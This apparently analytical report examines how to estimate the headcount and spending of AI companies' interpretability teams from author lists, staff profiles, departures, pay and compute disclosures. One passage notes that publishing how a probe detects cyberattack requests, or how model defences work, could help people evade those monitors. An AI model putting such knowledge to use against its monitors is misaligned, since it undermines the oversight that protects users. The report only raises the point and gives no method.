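The formula assumes a closed population, meaning that nobody joins or leaves between the two lists. These lists are nine months apart, and the team was recruiting in early 2025. Suppose a team has 12 members at both dates and each has a two-thirds chance of signing a given post, so each list has about eight names. If the membership stays the same, five or six people will typically be on both lists, and the formula will give roughly 12. If three new members replace three old ones, only nine people could have signed both posts, and about four will have done so. The formula then gives (9 × 9) ÷ 5 − 1, or 15.2, although the team never had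 more than 12 members at once.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to be listed. Senior researchers generally sign more than junior ones, and engineers may sign very little. Suppose six people in a team of 12 sign everything and the other six each sign one post in six. Each list will have about seven names, with six people on both, and the formula will give a team size of about eight. The real lists are very close to this, with seven and eight names and six people on both. A team of 20 could also produce this pattern if six people signed everything and the other 14 each signed one post in ten, so the real team could be twice the size of the estimate.

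The third assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. The March update came from a project testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful for practical tasks, mainly detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues credit Lewis Smith, Conmy and McDougall with comparing ways of training the autoencoders on chat data, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and Conmy with testing them as detectors. Team members on unrelated projects had little reason to sign. The December post set out the team's strategy, based partly on what it had learned from this project, so the same people were likely to sign again. That increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

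Anthropic's 2024 author lists show how badly dependence between lists can distort the estimate. All ten people who signed the four research notes also signed the May paper, which has 26 authors. Because the longer list contains everyone on the shorter one, Chapman's formula gives a total of 26, as if no one were missing from the lists.

Anthropic's two main papers allow a test of the formula against the team's stated size. Their author lists have 25 and 26 names, with 12 in common, which gives (26 × 27) ÷ 13 − 1, or 53 people, nearly three times the stated size. This time the bylines included many employees from outside the team, and the team was hiring quickly. The formula's estimate was closer to the number of people at Anthropic who might help with an interpretability paper.

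The estimate for Google DeepMind, by contrast, is probably too low, since senior people dominate both lists and an outsider has little reason to think many of the signatories came from other teams. OpenAI's older lists look similar. Without Sutskever and Leike, they have eight and ten names with seven in common, which gives an estimate of 11.4 when 11 people were seen. In both cases the formula adds almost nothing to a plain count. For Google DeepMind, it is safer to say that around nine people were visible on the team at some point in 2025 and an unknown number of others were not.

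### Extra names and missing people

Author lists run too long mainly because they include outside contributors. Neel Nanda has supervised about 50 scholars through MATS, according to his mentor profile there, which is more than five times the nine people on the two Google DeepMind lists. An analyst who counted every co-author on Nanda's papers as a colleague would mostly be counting former scholars and their collaborators.

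One set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders had 14 authors, but only three of them, Conmy, McDougall and Nanda, were also listed on the team's March 2025 update. Ayonrinde, another of the 14, later led the fellows project in Anthropic's bulletin. The same person can therefore appear on two companies' author lists without being on the interpretability staff of either.

Fellows are harder to classify than academics because they may work on a company's project full time for months, and some later take a job there. For those who do, the analyst needs to know when they joined as well as where they work now. Excluding every former fellow would leave out real members, but counting everyone now on staff would credit the team with work they did before joining.

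Researchers missing from author lists are harder to find because there is no name to check. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a company might not publish safety research because the results could help competitors or foreign governments, or because staff don't want to write a paper. They considered interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some work on defending models against attack, which could teach attackers how to get around the defences.

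That distinction has weakened with the turn towards monitoring, because a detailed account of how a probe detects cyberattack requests could help someone evade it. Author lists are most likely to miss people doing practical work. Much of the implementation work at Google DeepMind's applied subteam will probably never become a paper. Engineers who maintain the tools for collecting activations may not be named on any papers either, although the rest of the team depends on them.

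Wrongly included names and missing team members can cancel out, so an inaccurate list can still give an accurate total. Of the 45 names on Northlake's papers, 17 belong to its 20-person interpretability team and 28 don't. An analyst who correctly removes 25 of the 28 is left with 20 names. The total is right, but three of the names are wrong and three members are missing. A less careful analyst who removes only 21 ends up with 24, which is still close. If the number of fellows doubled the next year and both analysts worked as before, their estimates would rise even if Northlake had hired nobody.

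### Counting papers

Some analysts count papers instead of people. The best-known example is a 2024 study by Delaney and colleagues, which examined which kinds of safety research companies were already doing so that funders could avoid duplicating it. They looked for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, checking the companies' websites by hand and searching a preprint server for relevant terms in titles. They then assigned each paper to the single best-fitting category.

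They found 80 papers, of which 19, or 24%, were on mechanistic interpretability. Only research on improving human feedback had more, with 31. The first version left out relevant papers because of a fault in their code, and they published a correction in September 2024. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate both changes of direction and most of Anthropic's growth.

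Interpretability's share of safety papers may differ from its share of safety staff. Google DeepMind's safety teams had 30 to 50 people in August 2024, and 24% of that is 7 to 12. This is close to the nine people on the 2025 lists, but the match could easily be a coincidence. The 24% combines three companies, and Google DeepMind's own share may have been quite different. A paper with 26 authors also counts the same as one with two. And if interpretability researchers publish more of their results than other safety researchers do, their share of the papers will be larger than their share of the staff.

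A newer count would also need a different definition of mechanistic interpretability. Delaney and colleagues defined it as developing tools to convert a model's weights into concepts that people can use. A study of probes used in a product would fit that definition poorly and might be classified under robustness or safety evaluations, although it passes the internals test.

### Contributor lists in model reports

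Companies also publish technical reports on their models, some with very long contributor lists. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 has 3,295 authors, according to Briefly's *Why it takes 3,295 people to write one Google AI paper*. Reported counts of 470 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 are unconfirmed. Anthropic is not known to publish a comparable list.

These lists are too broad to show the size of a small research group. If Google DeepMind had 30 people working on interpretability and all of them were on the Gemini 2.5 list, they would make up less than 1% of it. A longer list also doesn't prove that a company has grown, since the company may have decided to credit more people.

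A model report can still help with a name the analyst already has. If someone is listed on interpretability papers but a report also credits them under data or pretraining, that is a reason to check whether they belong to another team. A report that gives only names shows little more than that each person worked on the model in some way.

### Why papers per person is an unstable ratio

An analyst with only a paper count might divide it by the number of papers a typical researcher produces in a year. If Northlake published 10 interpretability papers in one year with a team of 20, it produced half a paper per person. If it publishes 20 the next year, the same ratio implies a team of 40.

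This calculation was always rough, because papers differ widely in size and companies change their minds about what to publish. The spread of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision, has made it much less reliable. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, a Financial Express article on the findings.

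Output per employee has risen as well, though by very different amounts in different jobs. Financial Express gives these increases for December 2025 to May 2026:

| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer | About 5.1 times |
| Data queries per scientist | 3.1 times |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 times |
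| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |

The study also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters produced much more code afterwards. Wilmers and colleagues saw output rise when they followed the same employees over time, so the company-wide increase isn't just due to hiring more productive people. How much of the increase the agents caused is less clear, since engineers who expect to benefit most from a tool are likely to adopt it first.

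None of these measures counts papers. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports the researchers' own caution that more code is not necessarily better. In a separate Anthropic survey, employees estimated their own productivity gain at 50%, far less than the rise in commits suggests.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job (Kwa 2026). He concludes from several standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This depends on the generous assumption that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Kwa presents the conclusion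 as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

The number of papers may have less than doubled. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. An interpretability team can run many more experiments with agents, but someone still has to decide which results to believe. Teams that use the extra capacity to monitor models or investigate incidents may publish no more than before.

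If output per person has not changed, Northlake's 20 papers imply a team of 40. If it has doubled, they imply a team of 20, and if it has grown as fast as commits at Anthropic, about eight. The agents do not belong in the total, because headcount and full-time equivalents measure people's work.

An analyst would need a ratio from the same company in the same year, and calculating that requires the headcount they are trying to find. An older ratio would be out of date, since the fivefold rise in commits took place within five months. A ratio from another company would work only if its researchers use agents to the same extent and publish the same share of their work.

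## Staff profiles and departures

Engineers who are never named on a paper usually still have LinkedIn profiles, so counting profiles can find some of the people missing from author lists, such as those who build monitors for a product. But interpretability staff are hard to pick out, because there may be only a few dozen among thousands of colleagues, many of whom have similar degrees and the same job title.

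### How a profile count works

An analyst first lists everyone whose profile gives the company as their current employer. A keyword search or a language model then flags the profiles that look like interpretability staff. Neither is reliable, so the analyst also has people rate a sample of profiles by hand, measures how often the automated results differ from their ratings, and adjusts the total.

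The search's sensitivity is the share of team members it finds, and its specificity is the share of non-members it correctly leaves out. A search that finds 8 of 10 interpretability researchers has a sensitivity of 0.8. If it wrongly flags 5 of 100 other employees, its specificity is 0.95.

Commercial data companies already count research staff from public information. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. This method may be good enough for estimating the size of a whole research division, although Nolan warns that the figure could be an undercount. It is much less useful for a single team, because one of the job titles Zeki includes is "member of technical staff", which doesn't show what the person works on. Zeki also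 leaves out managers, which makes little difference to the count for a division of thousands but would miss a tenth of a ten-person team with one manager.

### A test on three million employees

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, applied the method on a large scale and published its error rates. They wanted to know how many people at IT consultancies could do machine learning research, because they might be able to take on AI safety projects. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that appeared to offer machine learning consulting. According to LinkedIn, these 403 employed about 3.27 million people.

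To measure errors, Schons and colleagues collected 585 LinkedIn profiles, and two people independently rated each one. A profile passed if it suggested that the person could train a model such as GPT-2 from scratch, work out why training had gone wrong, and turn a research paper into working code. Of the profiles, 153 passed. The sample came mainly from consultancies, but they added staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several small safety organisations to include enough experts.

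They then tried keyword filters and language models on the same profiles. One filter looked for terms such as "interpretability", "mats scholar" and "research scientist", and another rejected profiles containing words such as "management", "customer" and "today". A filter combining the two made few false alarms but missed most of the experts:

| Method | Experts found, of 153 | Non-experts wrongly flagged, of 432 |
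|---|---|---|
| Combined keyword filter | 46 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 109 | 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 111 | 57 |
| Three filters and three models together | About 121 | About 32 |

The last row comes from a statistical model that weighs all six verdicts on a person and allows for several methods making the same mistake. Its sensitivity was 0.79 and its specificity was 0.926. These figures may be slightly too high, because Schons and colleagues chose their keywords using 421 of the 585 profiles on which they later tested them.

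The statistical model also needs a starting assumption about the share of employees who are experts. Schons and colleagues assumed an average of 10% at companies with fewer than 100 employees, 5% at those with 100 to 1,000, 1% at those with 1,000 to 10,000, and 0.1% at larger companies.

They estimated that there were 1,121 experts across all 403 consultancies, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, even though they had hand-rated profiles, three language models and a careful treatment of error. They detected no experts at 126 of the companies. They also gave eight consultancies a three-day research programming task and recommended five of them, two only conditionally. The task confirmed that some consultancies have skilled people, but it didn't test the headcount estimates.

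### Why the method failed on Anthropic

Schons and colleagues also ran their method on companies where they had a good idea of the answer. It estimated zero experts at the British Museum and Patagonia, the clothing company. This is weaker support than it looks, because they had assumed in advance that only one in 10,000 employees at such organisations was an expert.

The method estimated that Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees on LinkedIn, had nine machine learning researchers, with a range of 1 to 26. This is far too low, since a single Anthropic interpretability paper had 26 authors in May 2024, when the company was much smaller. The researchers who used the method also call the result implausible and give two reasons for it.

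The researchers had no language-model ratings of Anthropic's staff, only LinkedIn's totals for the three keyword filters, which ranged from 76 to 276 people. They generated artificial employees whose keyword matches added up to those totals, ran the statistical model on them, and halved the result. They based the halving on a comparison of artificial and real data at companies where they had both.

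The other reason is that they started by assuming 1% of Anthropic's staff were experts, the share they expected for its size group, because it had 2,000 employees. The share is far higher at a company that trains frontier models, though 1% may suit a consultancy.

The assumed share of experts probably caused more of the error than the artificial data did. Schons and colleagues estimated the number of experts at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, twice, getting 43 with artificial data and 45 with real language-model ratings. Because Cohere had just over 800 employees, they had assumed that 5% of its staff were experts. For OpenAI, they had real ratings but assumed 1%, and the method gave only 96 experts among 6,500 employees. Better data alone would therefore probably not have corrected the Anthropic estimate.

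The OpenAI figures also suggest that error rates measured on one group of people don't apply to another. GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 13% of the non-experts in the hand-rated sample. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged several hundred people at OpenAI, and about 860 if the company had no experts. It flagged 454 people in total, including experts. This is probably because many non-experts in the sample were technical consultants whose profiles were full of machine learning terms, while OpenAI also employs lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, whom a language model can easily rule out.

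This problem is harder for interpretability teams. Schons and colleagues' definition covers machine learning researchers of every kind, so even a correct figure for Anthropic would have included most of its research staff. A search for interpretability researchers has to pick them out from that larger group, but an alignment researcher who once used probes may have nearly the same profile as a member of the interpretability team.

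### Correcting for wrong classifications

The usual correction starts from the fact that a search flags two groups of people, the true members it finds and the non-members it mistakes for them:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It is simpler than the model Schons and colleagues used, and it makes the weak point easier to see.

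Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 2,300 employees, about as many as Observer reported for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that 60 of them work on interpretability. Suppose also that a search for interpretability staff is just as accurate as the combined method was for machine learning experts.

| | Employees | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do interpretability | 60 | 47 | 13 |
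| Do other work | 2,240 | 166 | 2,074 |
| Total | 2,300 | 213 | 2,087 |

The search flags 213 people, 166 of them incorrectly, so only about one in five is a real member of the interpretability staff. In the sample of 585 profiles, about four in five of the people flagged were real experts. The error rates are the same, but the proportion is lower here because interpretability staff make up 2.6% of the company, while experts made up 26% of the sample.

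An analyst who knows the error rates can still recover the right answer. The flagged share is 213 ÷ 2,300, or 9.26%, and the formula gives (0.0926 + 0.926 − 1) ÷ (0.79 + 0.926 − 1), which is 2.6%, or 60 people. But the analyst has to know the specificity very precisely:

| Specificity the analyst assumes | Estimated interpretability staff |
|---|---|
| 0.906 | −5 |
| 0.926 (correct) | 60 |
| 0.946 | 121 |

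An error of two percentage points in specificity, in either direction, is enough to double the estimated team size or reduce it to zero. Errors of that size are common. Schons and colleagues measured specificity on 432 non-experts, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points even if the people sampled are just like those at the company. To reduce the standard error in the estimated team size to six people, an analyst would have to rate more than 18,000 non-members by hand, about eight times the company's entire staff.

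Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a search is good enough. The combined method classified 89% of the profiles in the sample correctly, but a search that flagged nobody at the example company would classify 97% of its employees correctly.

A much better method is to use the search only to shorten the list, then read the 213 flagged profiles. If a careful reader recognises the 47 real members, dividing 47 by the sensitivity of 0.79 accounts for those the search missed and again gives 60. Specificity no longer matters, because the reader has removed the false alarms. Sensitivity is also uncertain, but with 153 experts in the sample, that uncertainty only widens the estimate to about 55 to 65. The work would take a few days.

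That range still depends on people describing their work in their profiles. If half of the 60 wrote only "member of technical staff" and the search missed all of them, it would find at most 30 people. Dividing by 0.79 would give at most 38, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Checking the search against people already known from author lists would help, though people who publish papers probably also write fuller profiles.

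### Profiles that are out of date

Even a profile that names the right team may be years old. For example, Arthur Conmy was to lead Google DeepMind's applied interpretability subteam in 2025. On the current version of his website, where the list of papers was last updated on 2 June 2026, Conmy writes that he works on post-training to better align Gemini and describes mechanistic interpretability as past work. Another page on the same site, which lists no paper later than 2023, still lists him on the Language Model Interpretability team. MATS's profile *Arthur Conmy*, which mentions research from late 2025, also lists him on that team.

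The recent page is the best evidence of his job, so an analyst should not count him as a member of the named team. It is harder to tell how much he contributes to the company's wider interpretability effort, because he may still spend some of his time on model internals. One of his 2026 papers is about how language models compute the confidence they express. He wrote another, on subliminal learning, with Neel Nanda and Sen Rajamanoharan of the interpretability team.

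The evidence about Josh Engels also conflicts. In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that he had recently persuaded Engels to leave a PhD in interpretability early and join his team. Engels has posts in the interpretability team's series of informal updates on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. But MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)* lists him on the wider AGI Safety and Alignment team, working on post-training science and alignment stress testing. The sources could describe different periods, or one job that covers all of this work. The interpretability team said in December 2025 that it would take on work beyond model internals, so post-training science could fall within its new scope.

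People who have resigned can also stay on the payroll. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes reports that Google DeepMind holds some AI researchers to non-compete clauses of 6 to 12 months, during which they are paid but have no active work. These researchers may still count as employees and may not have changed their profiles, but they add nothing to the team's full-time-equivalent staffing.

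### What a named departure confirms

A public resignation can settle some of these questions because it usually includes a name, a role and a date. It also shows when an analyst should remove a name from a list, which is worth doing for small teams because one departure can change the headcount by 10%.

Engels's departure is the clearest documented case of someone leaving an interpretability team in 2026. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), published on 11 September, reports that he was leaving Google DeepMind for independent AI safety research. His profiles conflict on whether he was still on the interpretability team, so the team may not have lost a member that month, but the company lost someone who had done interpretability there within the past year.

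No such report covered Conmy's move, presumably because he stayed at the company. Transfers like his shrink the named team as much as resignations do, and outsiders usually learn of them only from someone's website. Moves between companies are easier to spot because a new affiliation eventually appears on a paper, as it did for Jeff Wu (OpenAI to Anthropic) and Callum McDougall (Anthropic to Google DeepMind).

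Most of the publicity in September 2026 concerned Anthropic, but the researchers in the news were not from its interpretability team. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he had left two weeks earlier and would join METR. He had managed the Scalable Oversight team, a different part of Anthropic's safety work. Jacob Coxon resigned the same month.

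Press reports sometimes confuse departing researchers with one another. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, identifies Coxon as the one who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'* attributes that career to Benton, along with a background in pretraining research. The same article describes him as the former manager of the Scalable Oversight team, so someone sorting departures by team would find two jobs for one person. A departing researcher's own statement, when there is one, is a better source than press reports.

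Departures also get much more attention than hires. Nolan reports that, according to Zeki's data, Anthropic gained 22 research and engineering staff for every one who left in 2025. The ratio at OpenAI was 5.7 to one. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 to one in the second quarter of 2023 to about two to one in the third quarter of 2026. A list of resignations could make Anthropic's research staff appear to be shrinking when it was growing faster than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's.

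### Counts from former employees

Former employees sometimes disclose headcounts that the company has never published. The best-known case is from August 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

These figures are useful because they come from a former insider, but they are not official. Kokotajlo had left four months before the article appeared, so he must have learned of the latest resignations from public announcements or from friends who were still there. He also gave no list, and AGI safety has no sharp boundary. Google DeepMind's own answer to a similar question that month was 30 to 50.

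Interpretability was only part of OpenAI's AGI safety group. Goldman names ten people who left, and at least three of them, Wu, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had co-authored OpenAI's older interpretability papers. Author lists suggest that the core interpretability group had about 11 people in 2023 and early 2024. If it had shrunk in the same proportion as the AGI safety group, about six would have remained. But the AGI safety group also included governance researchers, so there is little reason to expect equal losses across it.

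Other writers soon changed the figures as they repeated them. Going from about 30 people to 16 is a loss of 47%, which Goldman correctly called nearly half. Obsolete's *End of an Era* changed this to more than half. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI's Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* applied the numbers to the Superalignment team, a narrower group that OpenAI had dissolved in May, and described Kokotajlo as a former member of it. An analyst who found all three articles might mistake this single estimate for three separate ones.

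Closing a team can produce a more exact count, because someone has to decide where each member goes. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved that team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026. Platformer reports that the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, and nothing suggests that its members worked on interpretability. The Next Web describes mission alignment as the successor to Superalignment, so readers could mistake the seven employees for all that remained of OpenAI's main alignment research group. Closing a team also doesn't necessarily end its work. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining safety researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

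### From departures to team size

Estimates of a team's size from departures depend on the assumed departure rate. A team that lost three people last year presumably had about 30 members if a tenth leave each year, or about 15 if a fifth do. Such estimates are tempting because departures are sometimes the only public information about a team.

The attrition rate is the easier part to estimate, but it is still uncertain. Nolan gives retention rates from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, for employees hired over the previous two years. These rates don't translate directly into annual attrition. If SignalFire followed everyone for a full two years, 80% retention means about 11% left each year. If it counted everyone hired during those two years, the average employee had been there only about a year, and annual attrition was closer to 20%.

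| Company | Retention | Annual attrition over a full two years | Annual attrition over one year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | About 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 22% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | About 33% |

Zeki's figures suggest a lower departure rate at Anthropic. Its research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year from 2022, and in 2025 it had 22 arrivals per departure. Together, these figures imply that the number leaving each year was about 7% of the staff at the start of that year (1.52 ÷ 21). This is only a rough figure because it combines a growth rate averaged over several years with a ratio for a single year. At that rate, three departures in a year would imply a team of about 43.

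Chance affects the estimate more than the choice of departure rate does. A team that loses an average of three people a year will lose nobody in about one year in 20, and six or more in about one year in 12. If three departures are observed in a year, the standard 95% interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 a year. Dividing the low end by a 20% departure rate gives a team of 3 and dividing the high end by 10% gives 88, a range so wide that a single author list gives a better estimate.

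The calculation also assumes that outsiders hear of every departure. If two more people had left quietly, the estimate would rise from 15–30 to 25–50 before any allowance for chance. Researchers who leave in protest are easy to find, but someone who leaves to start a PhD or look after a child may never announce it.

Departures are useful for correcting a list of names. Two author lists from 2025 showed nine people on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Conmy and Engels. By late September 2026, one of these two described his job as post-training and the other had announced that he was leaving. That leaves at most seven of the original nine, plus anyone who has joined since.

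## From headcount to spending

Two interpretability teams of the same size can cost very different amounts. One might pay mostly in cash and run small experiments, while the other gives its staff shares worth more than their salaries and trains tools on the company's largest models. To compare a company with a university group, a funder has to convert people into money:

spending = people × full cost per person + compute + outside grants and fellowships

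| Term | What it covers | Public signals |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff time in full-time equivalents (FTE) | Stated sizes, author lists, staff profiles |
| Full cost per person | Salary, payroll taxes, insurance, office space and shares | Advertised pay, share-based pay in company filings |
| Compute | Chips, storage and AI agents | Company-wide compute bills, the share used for safety, accounts of single projects |
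| Outside grants and fellowships | Payments to people who aren't on the staff | Grant announcements, fellowship terms, fellows' names on papers |

### Salaries

Job advertisements are the best evidence of pay, partly because California and New York require employers to publish a range. In 2024 Anthropic offered $320,000 to $485,000 for a manager of its interpretability team. The team had 18 members that June. If all of them earned salaries in that range, the team's salaries totaled between $5.8 million and $8.7 million a year.

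Most of the 18 were not managers, so the range is only a proxy for their pay. OpenAI's more recent range for interpretability researchers, $310,000 to $460,000, would give a similar total of $5.6 million to $8.3 million. Anthropic's range for interpretability scientists in March 2026, $350,000 to $850,000, would give $6.3 million to $15.3 million.

The true total is unlikely to be near either end, because no company pays everyone the minimum or everyone the maximum. If each of 18 salaries were equally likely to fall anywhere in Anthropic's 2026 range, the total would usually be within $1.2 million of $10.8 million. The bigger risk is that salaries are concentrated in one part of the range, since a company may advertise a very high maximum to allow exceptions for one or two senior people and pay most of the team much less.

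The cash cost of an employee includes payroll taxes, health insurance, pension contributions and rent as well as salary. Adding 20% to salary is a reasonable allowance for these, though this is an assumption. An analyst can do a little better for Google DeepMind's London staff, because the British company's annual accounts have to include total wages, social security and pension costs. Dividing the sum of these by the average number of employees gives an average cost per person.

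### Shares

Share-based pay probably costs Anthropic more than salaries do. Companies record it as an expense even though they pay no cash. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion in share-based pay in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, 2,300 a year later and 5,300 in September 2026. If its workforce grew at a steady percentage rate between those dates, it averaged about 1,500 people in 2025 and 3,100 in the first half of 2026. Dividing share-based pay by these averages gives about $0.8 million per employee in 2025 and an annual rate of $1.4 million per employee in early 2026. Using the September headcount instead would give only $0.8 million for early 2026, because it includes many people who had not yet joined.

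These averages leave out most of what Anthropic has promised its newer staff. The company grants restricted stock units (RSUs), which usually turn into shares over four years if the employee stays. Anthropic's RSUs also depended on the company going public. Accounting rules excluded their cost from expenses until that became probable, so the $2.2 billion includes none of it. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion at once if it had gone public on 30 June 2026, with a further $23.7 billion to follow over an average of 2.1 years. Other share awards would add $3.1 billion over about 1.3 years.

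Spreading the later amounts evenly gives about $13.7 billion a year (23.7 ÷ 2.1 + 3.1 ÷ 1.3). Anthropic had perhaps 4,000 employees in June, so this is about $3.4 million a year per employee.

Results for the third quarter of 2026 provide a check on the recorded expense. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. On revenue of $17 billion, that margin implies an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, $3.1 billion above the unadjusted result. Subtracting the donation charges leaves about $1.1 billion of share-based pay. This is the same quarterly rate as in the first half, although the company had many more employees.

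| Period | Share-based pay | Average staff | Per employee per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.2bn | 1,500 | $0.8m |
| First half of 2026 | $2.2bn in six months | 3,100 | $1.4m |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.1bn in three months | 4,600 | $1.0m |
| Awards not yet recorded on 30 June 2026 | $13.7bn a year | 4,000 | $3.4m |

The third-quarter drop probably occurred because a growing share of Anthropic's staff held RSUs whose cost had not yet been recorded in the accounts, not because Anthropic had become less generous. That cost should appear soon, since Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. The fourth-quarter accounts will include the catch-up charge for earlier work, so multiplying that quarter's cost by four would greatly overstate the annual cost.

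The choice of figure matters far more than the choice of salary range. For a team of 18 on the 2024 manager's salaries, the annual total changes like this:

| Share-based pay per person | Salaries and shares for 18 people |
|---|---|
| None | $5.8m to $8.7m |
| $0.8m | $20m to $23m |
| $1.4m | $31m to $34m |
| $3.4m | $67m to $70m |

The table shows that an estimate based on advertised salaries alone could be too low by a factor of 3 to 12. It combines 2024 salaries with later share awards, so it does not estimate the team's cost in 2024.

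A company-wide average may also be a poor estimate for interpretability researchers. They could receive much more than a recruiter or a salesperson, and recorded costs can vary widely within a team because companies generally value a stock award at the share price on the day they grant it. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 may hold very valuable shares that the company recorded as a small expense, while a colleague who joined in 2026 at a much higher share price may appear several times as expensive.

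An estimate of how much cash a company sets aside for interpretability should leave out shares. But a funder who wants to know what it would take to keep the same researchers at a university should include them, because the researchers will count their shares when comparing the two jobs.

### Compute

Anthropic discloses its total compute spending but not the share that goes to interpretability. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts compute and infrastructure at $7.3 billion for 2025 and almost $9 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the 2026 figure. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost at most an estimated $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs its compute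 as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides what each workload gets.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of its AI R&D compute had gone to safety work in one week of July. If the $5.93 billion is a fair measure of R&D compute, and if that week was typical, safety work used about $360 million of compute in six months, or $710 million a year. What this implies for interpretability depends on its share of the safety total, which is unknown:

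| Interpretability's share of safety compute | Compute per year |
|---|---|
| 2% | $14m |
| 10% | $71m |
| 25% | $178m |
| 50% | $356m |

A single week is a weak basis for an annual figure. One large experiment could raise the safety share for a few days, and a large training run elsewhere in the company could lower it. The dollar conversion also applies a July percentage to spending from January to June. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, so 6% of R&D compute was probably worth more in July than in the spring.

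The 6% isn't a strict ceiling on interpretability compute either. Running a monitor that reads activations in a product may count as serving customers, and the interpretability team's joint project with Pretraining may count as model development. Both would pass the internals test without appearing in the safety share.

Single projects also give a sense of the scale of spending. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for its small open Gemma 2 models. The company reported that training them took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, the middle model in that family, and that it saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. That is more than 200 times the 100 terabytes that Anthropic had described shuffling a month earlier.

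We can roughly price both quantities. Training Gemma 2 9B took about 4.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (six for each of its 9 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens), and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²². A chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 45,000 hours, or $135,000 at $3 an hour. Storing 20 pebibytes at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $450,000 for each month that Google DeepMind kept the data. These prices are illustrative, and Google presumably pays less for its own hardware, but storage could easily have cost more than the computing.

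For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. At the same price, that storage would cost $2.2 million a month. These are among the largest public interpretability projects, and each would still fit within a budget of several million dollars. Similar work on a company's largest models would cost much more, because Gemma models are small enough for outside researchers to run.

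AI agents now add to a team's spending even when it trains no large models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of the performance gap they had been asked to work on. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The agents' compute cost about $22.50 per agent-hour, though the project was not about interpretability. If the 19 agent-hours for every employee-hour in Anthropic's research organisations cost the same, agents for one researcher working 1,800 hours a year would cost about $770,000, nearly as much as the top advertised salary.

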